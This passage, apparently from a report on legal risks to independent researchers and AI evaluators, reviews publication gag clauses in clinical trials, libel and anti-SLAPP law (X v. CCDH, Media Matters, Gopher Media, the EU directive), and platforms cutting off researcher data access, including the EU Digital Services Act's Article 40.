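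By then Immune Response had begun arbitration against Kahn and the university, seeking $7 million to $10 million. The law firm note *Disputes with Investigators over Publication of Clinical Trial Data* (Wiggin and Dana, 2001) described the claim as one for violating confidentiality obligations. The company argued that nobody should have published until all the trial's investigators had a chance to "review and agree on a manuscript", in the words of BioCentury's *Immune Response falls on arbitration news*. It is sensible for every investigator in a large trial to review the paper, but if they all have to agree, one who sides with the company can hold it up indefinitely.

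The company also complained that the article left out favorable data from a group of 250 patients. The article had discussed that group and reported no significant difference between Remune and placebo, according to BioCentury's *Immune Response, University of California infectious diseases news*. Kahn and Dong worked at the same university, but Dong withdrew her paper when a lawsuit was only a possibility, while Kahn published after the sponsor had begun arbitration.

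### Peter Wilmshurst and English libel law

A researcher can also get into trouble by refusing to put his name to a paper. Peter Wilmshurst, an English cardiologist, helped lead a trial of a device made by NMT Medical of Boston. The device closed a small hole between the chambers of the heart, a defect that some doctors suspected of causing migraines. Migraines stopped in 3 of the 74 patients who received the device and 3 of the 73 who had a sham operation. Wilmshurst declined to be an author of the published report, saying he had not been allowed to see all the data.

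In October 2007, at a conference in Washington, Wilmshurst told a reporter for a North American medical website that he had doubts about the trial. NMT sued him for libel in London, where he had to prove that his statements were true, but did not sue the website. NMT later sued him again over a BBC radio interview in which he had discussed the first case. His lawyer worked on a no-win, no-fee basis, but in England the loser normally also pays the winner's costs, and Wilmshurst said he could lose his house. The case ended without a trial in 2011 because NMT went out of business.

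Campaigners for libel reform used his case and that of the science writer Simon Singh, whom the British Chiropractic Association had sued over a newspaper column. Parliament passed the Defamation Act 2013, most of which took effect in England and Wales in January 2014. Section 6 makes statements about scientific or academic matters in scientific or academic journals privileged, which protects them from defamation claims even if they are wrong. The privilege applies only if the journal's editor and at least one independent expert reviewed the statement's merit before publication. It also covers fair and accurate summaries of the statement, but a claimant can defeat it by proving malice.

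Section 6 would have protected the published report of the trial, but not Wilmshurst's criticism of it, which he made to a reporter. It also does not apply to preprints or to reports that evaluators post on their own websites, which is how many AI evaluations appear. Because it covers only defamation, a sponsor can still sue for breach of contract, as Boots might have done.

Other parts of the act would have helped Wilmshurst more. A company must now show that a statement caused it serious financial loss, or is likely to. A defendant can also win by showing that he reasonably believed it was in the public interest to publish on a matter of public concern. The act restricts suits against people who live abroad, but he lived in England. The act is not an anti-SLAPP law, so a defendant may still have to pay for a long case before winning it.

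### What the reforms changed

Medicine's own reforms targeted the contracts between sponsors and researchers. In 2001 the leading medical journals said they would not publish studies whose sponsors had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors now recommends that researchers avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the data or their ability to analyse and publish it. A journal can enforce this only on papers submitted to it, and it usually has to rely on what the researchers say about their contract.

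That is a weak check, as Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) found in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*. They compared the protocols of trials approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003 with the articles that followed. For 240 published trials, the protocol let the company at least review papers, but in 177 of them the article did not mention this. Another 25 articles suggested that the authors had been free to publish as they liked, but for 18 of those the protocol described a restriction.

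University bans on gag clauses apply earlier, when a researcher can still refuse to sign. A ban is of little use if nobody reads the contracts. The University of California prohibited vetoes when Dong signed her contract, but it did not generally require central review until 1993. The University of Toronto's policy had expressly allowed a sponsor to impose a 12-month publication ban after a project ended, so the university would probably have approved Olivieri's contract if she had submitted it. In March 2001 it announced that it would prohibit clauses that could stop researchers from disclosing risks to patients. That year CAUT reported that institutions elsewhere in Canada and the United States had recently approved clauses even more restrictive than Olivieri's. Researchers also worry that sponsors will take their money to a more compliant university or to a commercial testing firm.

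Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, looked for such clauses in 42 more recent trials with industry involvement, which Danish ethics committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. They obtained protocols and other documents through freedom-of-information requests. The table compares the trials that companies fully sponsored with earlier samples.

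| Trials approved | Country | Documents counted | With publication constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–95 | Denmark | 44 industry-initiated trials | 40 (91%) |
| 2000–03 | Switzerland, Germany, Canada | 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement | 393 (86%) |
| 2004 | Denmark | 44 industry-initiated trials | 41 (93%) |
| 2012–13 | Denmark | 32 fully industry-sponsored trials | 29 (91%) |

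The samples are not strictly comparable, but they give no evidence that restrictions became rarer after the journals' 2001 declaration. The percentages overstate how often a company could suppress a result, because they include contracts that only let it read a draft. The sponsor could delay publication in 21 of the 42 recent Danish trials, and in 13 the researchers had to comply with its comments. Those 13 are the most worrying, because the sponsor could change the article's content. None of the patients' consent forms mentioned these restrictions. The study did not measure how often sponsors used their powers, and the contracts are now more than a decade old.

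Trial registration makes suppression easier to notice without changing the contract. Before the first patient joins, the sponsor or researcher enters the trial in a public database and states what it will measure. If no results appear, outsiders can tell that they are missing, and if the article reports a different outcome from the one planned, they can see the change. Since 2005 the leading medical journals have refused to publish new trials that were not registered in time, and a 2007 US law also requires many sponsors to post results.

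The record is only useful if it is complete. Paludan-Müller and colleagues searched registries for 1,401 trials that Danish committees had approved and could not find 794 of them. They probably missed some that were registered, because the committees' website gave few details to search with.

Registration might have helped Dong, since anyone could have seen that a study finished in 1990 was still unpublished four years later. It would have done little for Olivieri's patients, who needed to hear about a risk while they were still taking the drug.

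## X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and laws against such suits

In July 2023 X, the social media company formerly called Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit with branches in London and Washington that reports on hate speech and false health claims online. X sued under its ordinary terms of service, whereas Boots could threaten Betty Dong because she had signed a contract about her own study. On March 25, 2024, Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the whole case, concluding that X had sued to punish CCDH for criticizing it (*Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike*, 2024).

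### What CCDH published and why X sued

X complained about three publications. *The Disinformation Dozen*, from March 2021, blamed twelve people for almost two-thirds of the anti-vaccine content on social media. An article from November 2022 disputed Elon Musk's claim that hate speech had fallen on Twitter, which he had just bought. *Toxic Twitter*, from February 2023, estimated that ten accounts Musk had let back onto the site would bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising.

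For *Toxic Twitter*, CCDH scraped 9,615 public posts, using a tool that ran searches on the site and copied the results. Twitter's terms prohibited scraping without its consent, and CCDH had accepted them when it opened an account in 2019. For the two earlier publications, CCDH searched Twitter data licensed to Brandwatch, a service that companies pay to track what people write about them. CCDH was not a Brandwatch customer, but X alleged that the European Climate Foundation, a Dutch charity that was one, had lent CCDH its login. Breyer had to assume for his ruling that X's factual allegations were true, so he did not decide whether CCDH had broken any contract.

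According to X, at least eight advertisers stopped spending after seeing CCDH's work, and at least five more put off planned campaigns. X sought "at least tens of millions of dollars" in damages.

X called the reports misleading but did not sue for defamation. A defamation claim would have required X to prove that the reports were false, and perhaps that CCDH knew this or was reckless about it. CCDH argued that X could not prove this and that X did not want to hand over evidence about what was on its platform. Asked about the lack of a defamation claim, X's lawyer told Breyer that "to us, this is a contract and intentional tort case". Breyer thought X wanted "to have it both ways" by avoiding the burdens of a defamation claim while seeking damages for harm to its reputation.

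X made four claims instead. It said CCDH had broken its terms of service by scraping and had violated the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking law, by using the borrowed login. The other two claims, which were nearly identical, accused CCDH of causing Brandwatch to break its promise to X to keep the data secure.

### How California's anti-SLAPP law works

A strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, is a suit used mainly to burden a critic with the cost of defence. Gurakar, writing for EFF, which had supported CCDH in court, classed X's suit as a SLAPP. An anti-SLAPP law lets the defendant get such a suit dismissed early, and the plaintiff often has to pay the defendant's legal fees.

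A defendant in a California state court can ask the judge to strike a claim against her. She must show that the claim arises from something she did in exercising her right to free speech or to petition the government, in connection with a public issue. If she does, the plaintiff must produce evidence that it will probably win. Discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses, stops while the judge decides. If the judge strikes the claim, the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees.

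Judge Breyer heard the case in federal court, where judges apply a weaker version of California's anti-SLAPP law. He asked only whether X's allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim.

X argued that the anti-SLAPP law did not apply because its complaint was about access to data, not speech. Breyer disagreed because collecting data for a report is a form of newsgathering, which California courts protect along with the report itself. Whether CCDH had collected the data lawfully mattered only later, when he considered whether X could win. This reasoning is useful to AI evaluators because a company is likely to sue over how they ran a test.

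X's lawyer also conceded that X had alleged no loss from the scraping alone. All the damages X claimed came from advertisers' reactions to what CCDH had published.

### Why each claim failed

Breyer struck the claim for breach of the terms of service because X sought damages that were not foreseeable. Under California law, someone who breaks a contract generally owes only for losses that were reasonably foreseeable when the contract was made. When CCDH agreed to the terms in 2019, it could not have foreseen that Musk would buy Twitter and restore banned accounts, or that advertisers would leave after reading a report about those accounts.

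The judge also found that the First Amendment barred these damages. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court had held that a public figure cannot avoid the strict requirements of defamation law by bringing a different legal claim over a publication. A federal appeals court applied that rule to Food Lion, a supermarket chain that sought compensation for sales it lost after a television network secretly filmed its food handling. Because Food Lion had not sued for defamation, it could not recover the lost sales. X similarly sought compensation for lost advertising without suing for defamation.

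X asked to amend its complaint to claim for the staff time it had spent investigating the scraping and the cost of preventing more, which it put at tens of thousands of dollars and possibly over $100,000. Judge Breyer refused because CCDH's report had named the tool and described the posts it collected, so he did not see what X had needed to investigate. He also reasoned that collecting 9,615 posts could not have strained X's servers. By comparison, LinkedIn blocks about 95 million automated scraping attempts a day. He suspected that X wanted to make CCDH spend more on its defence.

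The anti-SLAPP law does not cover federal claims, so Breyer dismissed the CFAA claim on ordinary grounds. X had to show a loss caused by technological harm, such as corrupted files. CCDH had damaged nothing, the servers belonged to Brandwatch, and X's legal fees did not count as such a loss. Breyer did not decide whether using somebody else's login was unauthorized access, so the ruling does not establish that researchers may share passwords.

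Breyer struck the two claims about Brandwatch's contract under the anti-SLAPP law. He reasoned that CCDH had not persuaded Brandwatch to do anything, and that if Brandwatch had failed to secure the data, it had done so before CCDH accessed it. These claims also sought the same forbidden damages. Breyer dismissed the case against the European Climate Foundation in a separate order (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd*, 2024).

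An AI company that sued a researcher for jailbreaking its model would face the same difficulty if its only loss was customers who left after reading the results. The ruling gives less help to an evaluator who publishes information she signed an agreement to keep confidential. Breyer distinguished X's case from *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), in which newspapers had promised a source anonymity and then printed his name. The source lost his job, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent him from suing. The newspapers had broken their promise by publishing, as the evaluator would, whereas CCDH had allegedly broken its contract by scraping.

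Breyer also left the ban on scraping in place. EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had argued that the ban was void because it harmed the public interest, but he did not need to decide that. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* described the groups' narrower argument that companies should not be able to use contract claims to collect damages for harm to their reputation. Breyer accepted much of that argument.

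### The appeal

X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024) asked the court to uphold the dismissal. The court heard the case on September 30, 2026, and the judges seemed skeptical of X. One questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

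CCDH had won at the first opportunity, but two and a half years later it was still defending the case, and the US had meanwhile targeted its chief executive with visa sanctions. Other researchers had noticed the suit well before the ruling. Breyer cited a 2023 survey of 167 academics and researchers, over half of whom said they feared that X would sue them over their findings or data. Respondents had cancelled, delayed or redirected more than 100 studies of X, but the survey does not show how many of those studies changed because of that fear, since X had also made its data harder to get.

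### X's suits against Media Matters

In November 2023 X sued another nonprofit, the left-leaning media watchdog Media Matters for America, in federal court in Texas. Media Matters had reported that X was showing major brands' ads next to neo-Nazi posts, and Musk had promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit" in response.

X alleged that Media Matters had manufactured the pairings of ads with extremist posts by using an account that followed only extremists and big advertisers and refreshing the page until the pairings appeared. AI evaluators should take this allegation seriously because they also look for rare failures by trying many times. If an evaluator publishes a model's alarming answer without saying how many attempts it took, the company can argue that the report is misleading.

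X also used a different legal theory in Texas. It sued for business disparagement, the Texas version of trade libel, which required it to argue that the report was false. The two cases might therefore have ended differently even before the same judge.

The choice of court mattered a great deal. Texas has an anti-SLAPP law, but in 2019 the federal appeals court that covers Texas held that it does not apply in federal court, as Jenner & Block's *An Erie October Surprise* explains. Media Matters therefore could not use it to seek an early dismissal with fees. In 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor allowed X's suit to proceed. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Ridiculous SLAPP Suit Gets Green Light from Partisan Judge* (2024), which is openly hostile to the suit, said the decision "basically means that Elon has won". That was legally premature, but a defendant who has to go through discovery bears much of the cost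 of losing even if she eventually wins.

In April 2026, after a long fight over the documents, a federal judge in Texas ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). X has a plausible reason to want the editorial material, since it has to show what Media Matters knew when it published. But having to identify its staff to a company whose owner has threatened it is itself a serious harm to a small organisation. Breyer had dismissed the CCDH case before X obtained any discovery.

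X also sued Media Matters abroad, including in Ireland. Media Matters had a potentially strong argument against these suits, because X's terms of service had sent disputes to courts in San Francisco. But it invoked that clause only after X had been suing in several places for 15 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters’ Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025). A federal judge in California still ordered X to halt the Irish case, but the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). An evaluator who gets sued should therefore check immediately which court the company's terms specify. The clause may not help her, since X changed its terms in November 2024 to send disputes to courts in Texas.

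Media Matters laid off about a dozen employees in May 2024. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that the group had run up about $15 million in legal fees in 20 months. The fees came from state and federal investigations of the group as well as from X's suits. The federal inquiry ended with a settlement in May 2026, according to LexBlog.

### What *Gopher Media* took away

Even in California, defendants have less protection in federal court than in state court. That protection weakened further on October 9, 2025, when eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit unanimously held in *Gopher Media v. Melone* that a defendant who loses an anti-SLAPP motion in federal court no longer has a right to appeal immediately. The defendant normally has to wait until the case is over, though the trial judge can permit an earlier appeal on an important and disputed point of law. The table draws on *Ninth Circuit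 Removes Right to Immediate Appeal* (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025).

| | California state court | Federal court in California |
|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiff needs to continue | Evidence that it will probably win | A legally valid complaint, or enough evidence to justify a trial if the defendant disputes the facts |
| Discovery during the motion | Stops automatically | Continues unless the judge stops it |
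| Changing the complaint after the motion | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Immediate appeal if the motion fails | Yes | No right to one since October 2025 |
| Legal fees if the motion succeeds | Plaintiff pays | Plaintiff pays, for now |

The judges did not decide whether California's law should apply in federal court. Four wrote that it should not, because it is procedural and federal courts have their own procedural rules. Two others wanted to keep at least a defendant's right to recover legal fees, which they saw as a substantive right that no federal rule contradicts. Most federal appeals courts that have considered such laws refuse to apply them, although the one in New York lets defendants recover fees under some state laws.

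*Gopher Media* did not hurt CCDH directly, because CCDH had won its motion. But Jenner & Block notes that the Ninth Circuit could reconsider whether the anti-SLAPP law applies in federal court in an appeal against a successful motion, such as X's. If the court stopped applying the law, X's claims would probably still fail, because Breyer tested them by the ordinary federal standard, but CCDH could lose its right to legal fees.

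The law firm also expects more plaintiffs to choose federal court, where defendants can no longer delay a case for a year or two by appealing. A plaintiff can get into federal court by including a federal claim. An AI company can usually try a claim under the CFAA, because evaluators run their tests on its computers. The anti-SLAPP law would not apply to that claim, so the evaluator might have to pay its own legal costs even if it defeated the claim.

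### Where the laws do not reach

About a dozen US states had no anti-SLAPP law in 2025. The laws in some other states mainly protect people who speak to government bodies, so they do little for someone who posts test results on a website. A company that operates nationwide can often find grounds to sue in one of these states.

Even California's law does not fully protect auditors from contract claims. A judge there will consider the substance of a claim rather than its label, as Breyer did, but a company with a good contract claim can still win. AI companies could also write their terms to avoid X's mistakes, for example by setting a fixed payment for each forbidden test so that they don't have to prove their losses, though courts may refuse to enforce a sum that amounts to a penalty.

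Companies could also make users accept new terms regularly. X argued that CCDH had agreed to later versions of its terms by staying on the site, which would have set a later date for judging what was foreseeable. The argument failed partly because the terms in force when CCDH published *Toxic Twitter* predated Musk's takeover. A company that had an evaluator accept new terms after her first critical report could more easily argue that she knew what losses another report might cause, but the First Amendment would still be an obstacle.

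### The European directive

The European Union adopted its own anti-SLAPP law, Directive 2024/1069, in April 2024. It protects people who speak on matters of public interest, expressly including through academic and scientific work. It also covers preparatory activity directly linked to that speech, so an evaluator could invoke it if a company sued over the testing rather than the report. Judges must be able to dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, and the claimant has to justify continuing. Judges can also order a claimant who has sued abusively to pay the defendant's costs, and can require the claimant to set money aside for those costs during the case.

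"Manifestly unfounded" is a hard standard to meet, so an arguable claim for breach of contract might survive it, even if the company sued mainly to silence a critic. The directive also applies only to cases with a cross-border element, so it would not cover a German company suing a German evaluator in Germany over a purely domestic matter. Countries may choose to protect defendants in domestic cases too.

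Unlike US law, the directive lets people who live in the EU seek compensation at home when a company from outside the EU brings an abusive suit against them in a foreign court. If an American company brought such a suit in Texas against an evaluator living in Paris, she could ask a French court for her costs, although she might have trouble collecting if the company had no assets in Europe.

EU directives take effect mainly through national laws, which member states had until May 7, 2026, to pass. Malta adopted its rules in 2024. The journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia was facing more than 40 libel suits there when a car bomb killed her in 2017, and campaigners named the directive after her.

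### What fee recovery would do for a small evaluator

The hypothetical evaluation group from the first section had a budget of $400,000 and a 5% chance each year of a suit that would cost $600,000 to defend. Suppose it could get the suit dismissed early for $150,000, and the judge ordered the company to repay $120,000. Each suit would then cost the group $30,000 instead of $600,000, and its expected annual cost would fall from $30,000 to $1,500.

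The group would still need $150,000 before it recovered any fees. If it saved $40,000 a year, it would have enough in just under four years, compared with fifteen years for a full defence. The chance of a suit in the first four years is about 19%. Fee recovery nearly eliminates the average cost, but a new organisation could still be unable to pay for its defence unless its lawyers agree to wait for payment. They may wait a long time if the company appeals, and they will want to be confident of winning. If the company can sue in a court that does not apply an anti-SLAPP law, the group would again need $600,000.

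### Whether early dismissal is fair to plaintiffs

Judges who dismiss cases early will sometimes dismiss valid ones. X raised a version of this objection, arguing that Breyer could not decide what CCDH had foreseen in 2019 without letting X look for evidence. Breyer replied that X had to allege a recoverable loss before it could demand discovery, and it had alleged nothing about what CCDH knew when it accepted the terms.

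The objection has more force in California's state courts, where a plaintiff needs evidence at a stage when the defendant may hold much of it. For example, a person falsely accused by a newspaper might need the newspaper's emails to prove that it knew the accusation was false. The law partly addresses this problem by letting the judge allow specific discovery if there is a good reason for it.

Defendants who use anti-SLAPP laws are also not always small or public-spirited. In *Gopher Media*, the restaurant's side had accused the company that used the law of paying its employees to post bad reviews. The trial judge considered the dispute private and rejected the company's motion, but under the old rule the company could have delayed the case by appealing. The Ninth Circuit's decision hurt critics facing baseless suits but helped plaintiffs with sound claims against defendants who want to stall.

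Plaintiffs with real losses can get past an anti-SLAPP motion. Planned Parenthood sued anti-abortion activists who had used false identities to enter its conferences and secretly record its staff. The activists argued that it was really suing over the videos they published. The trial judge declined to sort out the damages at the start of the case. He later excluded those that came from the public's reaction to the videos, but a jury awarded Planned Parenthood the costs of investigating the infiltration and improving its security. The Ninth Circuit upheld that award because Planned Parenthood would probably have spent the money even if nobody had published anything. An AI company could sue an evaluator whose tests had taken its service offline and recover the cost of restoring it, regardless of what she published.

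## Social media platforms that cut off researchers' access

Anti-SLAPP laws help only researchers who have been sued. Facebook never sued Laura Edelson or Damon McCoy of New York University over their study of political advertising, but in August 2021 it closed their accounts, which cut them off from most of the data they used. Twitter (now X) and Meta, Facebook's parent company, later withdrew data tools from researchers in general. The European Union has meanwhile given researchers a legal right to some platform data.

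### The Ad Observatory

In 2018 Facebook opened a public archive of political ads. Edelson, then a doctoral student in computer science, and McCoy, a professor, used it that year to show that Donald Trump was the site's biggest political advertiser. Facebook welcomed the work, according to WHYY's *How external researchers struggle to understand the 'black box' of Facebook*. But the archive did not show how advertisers targeted their ads, so researchers could not tell, for example, whether a misleading ad was aimed at the people most likely to believe it.

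Facebook did show each user some of this information, under the heading "Why am I seeing this ad?". The NYU team therefore built a browser extension called Ad Observer. The extension copied each ad a volunteer saw on Facebook, along with the targeting explanation, and sent both to NYU. About 16,000 people took part. The team published the results on a website, the Ad Observatory, together with data from Facebook's own archive.

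The volunteers' data also let the team check the archive. Edelson (2021) told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Laura Edelson* that the archive was missing more than 100,000 political ads. Facebook had deliberately excluded some categories, such as ads from organizations it classed as news publishers. The team also worked with researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven to study how well Facebook identified political ads. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) examined 33.8 million ads. GPB, a public broadcaster in Georgia, reported that when Facebook itself had to decide whether an ad was political, it missed 61% more political ads than it detected worldwide, and 55% of the ads it identified as political in the United States were not.

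Clark (2021), in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, gave Facebook's reasons for the ban. According to Clark, the extension scraped data in breach of Facebook's terms, and its makers had programmed it to evade detection. It also collected usernames and links to the profiles of people who had never agreed to take part. Clark wrote that Facebook had warned the team in summer 2020, before the extension launched, and sent a formal letter that October giving the team 45 days to stop. Facebook had also offered the researchers its own targeting data from the 2020 election, which Clark called more comprehensive than theirs, but they declined.

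Facebook had good reason to worry about data collection by academics. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's quiz app, which also gathered information about the quiz-takers' friends. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the resulting case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

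Edelson said that Facebook was protecting advertisers, whose names it published itself with their ads. Mozilla's *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* reported that the company, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the Ad Observer extension twice before recommending it and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends. Mozilla had its own dispute with Facebook over blocked research tools, but anyone could check the finding because the extension's code was public.

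Clark also wrote that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order", referring to the order from the settlement. Two days after the ban, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. The letter, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (Levine, 2021), called the suggestion that the order had required the ban "inaccurate" and said that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, Facebook had by then conceded that the researchers had violated privacy terms it had written in response to the order, but not the order itself.

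Levine's letter took away Facebook's legal excuse but did not restore the accounts. The FTC said an exception was allowed but did not claim the power to require one, and Facebook had already rejected a proposal for one. The Knight Institute's *Facebook Should Lift Restrictions on Public-Interest Journalism and Research* (2020) describes the institute's 2018 request that Facebook add a safe harbor to its terms for journalists and researchers who protected users' privacy. More than 200 researchers endorsed the idea the next year.

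The evidence that the ban was retaliation is more mixed than either side acknowledged. Facebook objected to the extension before it had produced any results, which suggests that the method did concern the company. Its earlier praise for Edelson and McCoy is weak evidence, because the study it praised had used only the official archive. But Facebook took no action for eight months after its November 2020 deadline passed. According to the Knight Institute, which represented Edelson and McCoy, Facebook then closed their accounts hours after Edelson told the company that they were studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol.

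The strongest evidence against Facebook is the effect of closing the researchers' accounts. The extension kept collecting the data that Facebook said it was worried about, but the researchers lost access to Facebook's ad archive and CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, both of which they had permission to use. Edelson told The Markup that the archive was the Observatory's main source, since the volunteers saw only a small fraction of all the ads. Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook's FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics* argued that Facebook was right on the core issue but had handled it badly.

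Researchers reached these tools through their personal Facebook accounts. Edelson could not ask a colleague to download the data, because users had to promise not to share it with anyone who lacked access, and she did not want to endanger anyone else's work. She estimated in Reimagining the Internet's *Before Laura Edelson was the DOJ's chief antitrust technologist* that the project was shut down for about nine months. The ban came about a week before the team planned to launch a version for the German election. Edelson and McCoy later resumed their research but were still banned and had to get the data through a partner, according to WHYY.

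### AlgorithmWatch and Instagram

Facebook ended a similar project in Germany without closing any accounts. In March 2020 the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch began asking volunteers to install a browser add-on that recorded what they were shown on Instagram, which Facebook owned. About 1,500 people installed it over 14 months. The group concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures that showed their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians probably reached more people if their pictures contained no text. Facebook denied both findings.

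In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the add-on broke its ban on automated data collection. By the group's account, Facebook said it would "mov[e] to more formal engagement" if they did not resolve the matter on Facebook's terms. Facebook also said that the add-on violated European privacy law by collecting pictures from people who had not joined the project. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted such data on arrival, as its published code showed. On July 13 the group ended the project and deleted the data it held, because it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars.

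Facebook denied to the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had threatened a lawsuit, and said it had looked for ways to let the project continue. Both accounts may be accurate, since "formal engagement" is not an explicit threat to sue, but a small nonprofit could reasonably take it as one. The timing counts against Facebook, which had criticised the research as early as May 28, 2020, about eleven months before it raised the terms of service.

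### Ending access for everyone

Before 2023, Twitter was the easiest large platform to study. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, academics could collect 10 million tweets a month for free through its application programming interface (API), a channel for requesting data in bulk. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter told researchers that free access would end. The new $100-a-month plan provided 10,000 tweets, a thousandth of the old allowance. Nieman Lab reported that plans for large users started at $42,000 a month. At that price, a year of access would cost $504,000, more than the budget of the hypothetical evaluation group in the first section.

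A price rise that applies to everyone is weak evidence of retaliation. A former employee told Dang, reporting for Reuters, that the company urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs. But the change stopped critical research. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) lost its access while still collecting data on whether Twitter enforced its own advertising rules. Botometer, an Indiana University tool for detecting automated accounts, stopped working, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2023). Musk had cited it when arguing about how many Twitter accounts were bots.

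Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Journalists and researchers had used the tool to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, has tighter restrictions and no real-time tracking, according to Tech Policy Press's *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*.

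The best-known count of lost research comes from a 2023 survey that Judge Breyer cited in X's case against CCDH. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for access to platform data, ran the survey at Reuters' request. Respondents reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform, and most of them blamed the API changes for the projects they had cancelled or paused. The coalition emailed the survey to its own members and to academic mailing lists, and researchers who had lost a project had more reason to answer, so the figures don't measure the share of all research on X that was affected.

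*RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) counted 33,306 studies that used Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The number published each year grew by a median of 25% until 2023, then fell by 13% after Twitter began charging for data access. Some of the fall may reflect declining interest in the platform, but many of the 2024 studies probably used data collected before the change, so the full effect may be larger.

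### Europe's right of access

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give researchers data. Article 40 creates two routes, one for public data and one for data that only the company can see. Researchers can use either route only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, a broad category that includes illegal content and harm to elections, children or fundamental rights. Researchers outside the EU can apply too.

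To get public data, such as posts anyone can read, a researcher applies directly to the platform. She doesn't have to work at a university, but she must be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what the project needs. The platform decides whether she meets these conditions. It may not refuse because it dislikes the topic, but it can say that her project falls outside the Act or that her application lacks detail.

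A researcher who wants a platform's private data must apply to a digital services coordinator, the national regulator that each EU country appoints under the Digital Services Act. She must belong to a research organisation and promise to publish her results free of charge. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its European base makes the final decision. For most of the big American platforms, that country is Ireland. If the coordinator approves the application, it orders the platform to provide the data.

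The platform then has 15 days to object, and it can do so only if it does not have the data or if providing the data would create a significant security weakness or expose confidential information, such as trade secrets. A platform that objects must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides. Only the coordinator can end the researcher's access, and it must hear from the researcher first. Facebook could not have cut off a researcher with this status in an afternoon, as it did Edelson, at least from the data the coordinator had approved.

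The private route opened only in October 2025, so most of the evidence concerns public data. For *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues surveyed 180 researchers and interviewed 19, mostly in Europe and the United States. The table shows the status of applications to four of the programs at the time of the survey.

| Program | Applied | Accepted | Refused | No decision reported |
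|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 31 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| TikTok | 21 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta Content Library | 19 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| YouTube | 11 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

The respondents were volunteers, and some received access later, so the real success rate was probably higher. The interviews show more clearly how platforms used their discretion. X told one researcher that her study of hate speech fell outside the Act's scope, and she found no way to contest the decision. TikTok rejected a researcher at a publicly funded institute because the institute was not a university, although regulators had told him that such institutes should qualify.

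In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Act, according to Chan's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*. The fine covered X's blue checkmarks and advertising archive as well as researchers' access to data. The Commission objected that X's terms forbade even eligible researchers to collect public data independently, for example by scraping. It also found that obstacles in X's application process had undermined research into several systemic risks, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The objection to X's terms may prove the more useful finding, because it implies that a platform cannot use its terms to ban scraping by researchers who qualify under Article 40.

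The Commission did not accept X's compliance plan until July 2026 (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). X then had six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE*, 2026), so researchers may have to wait until January 2027, more than a year after the fine. Few doctoral students or researchers on short-term grants can wait that long. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September 2026 talk in which the researcher Katrin Weller described Article 40 as helpful but imperfect.

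### The American proposal

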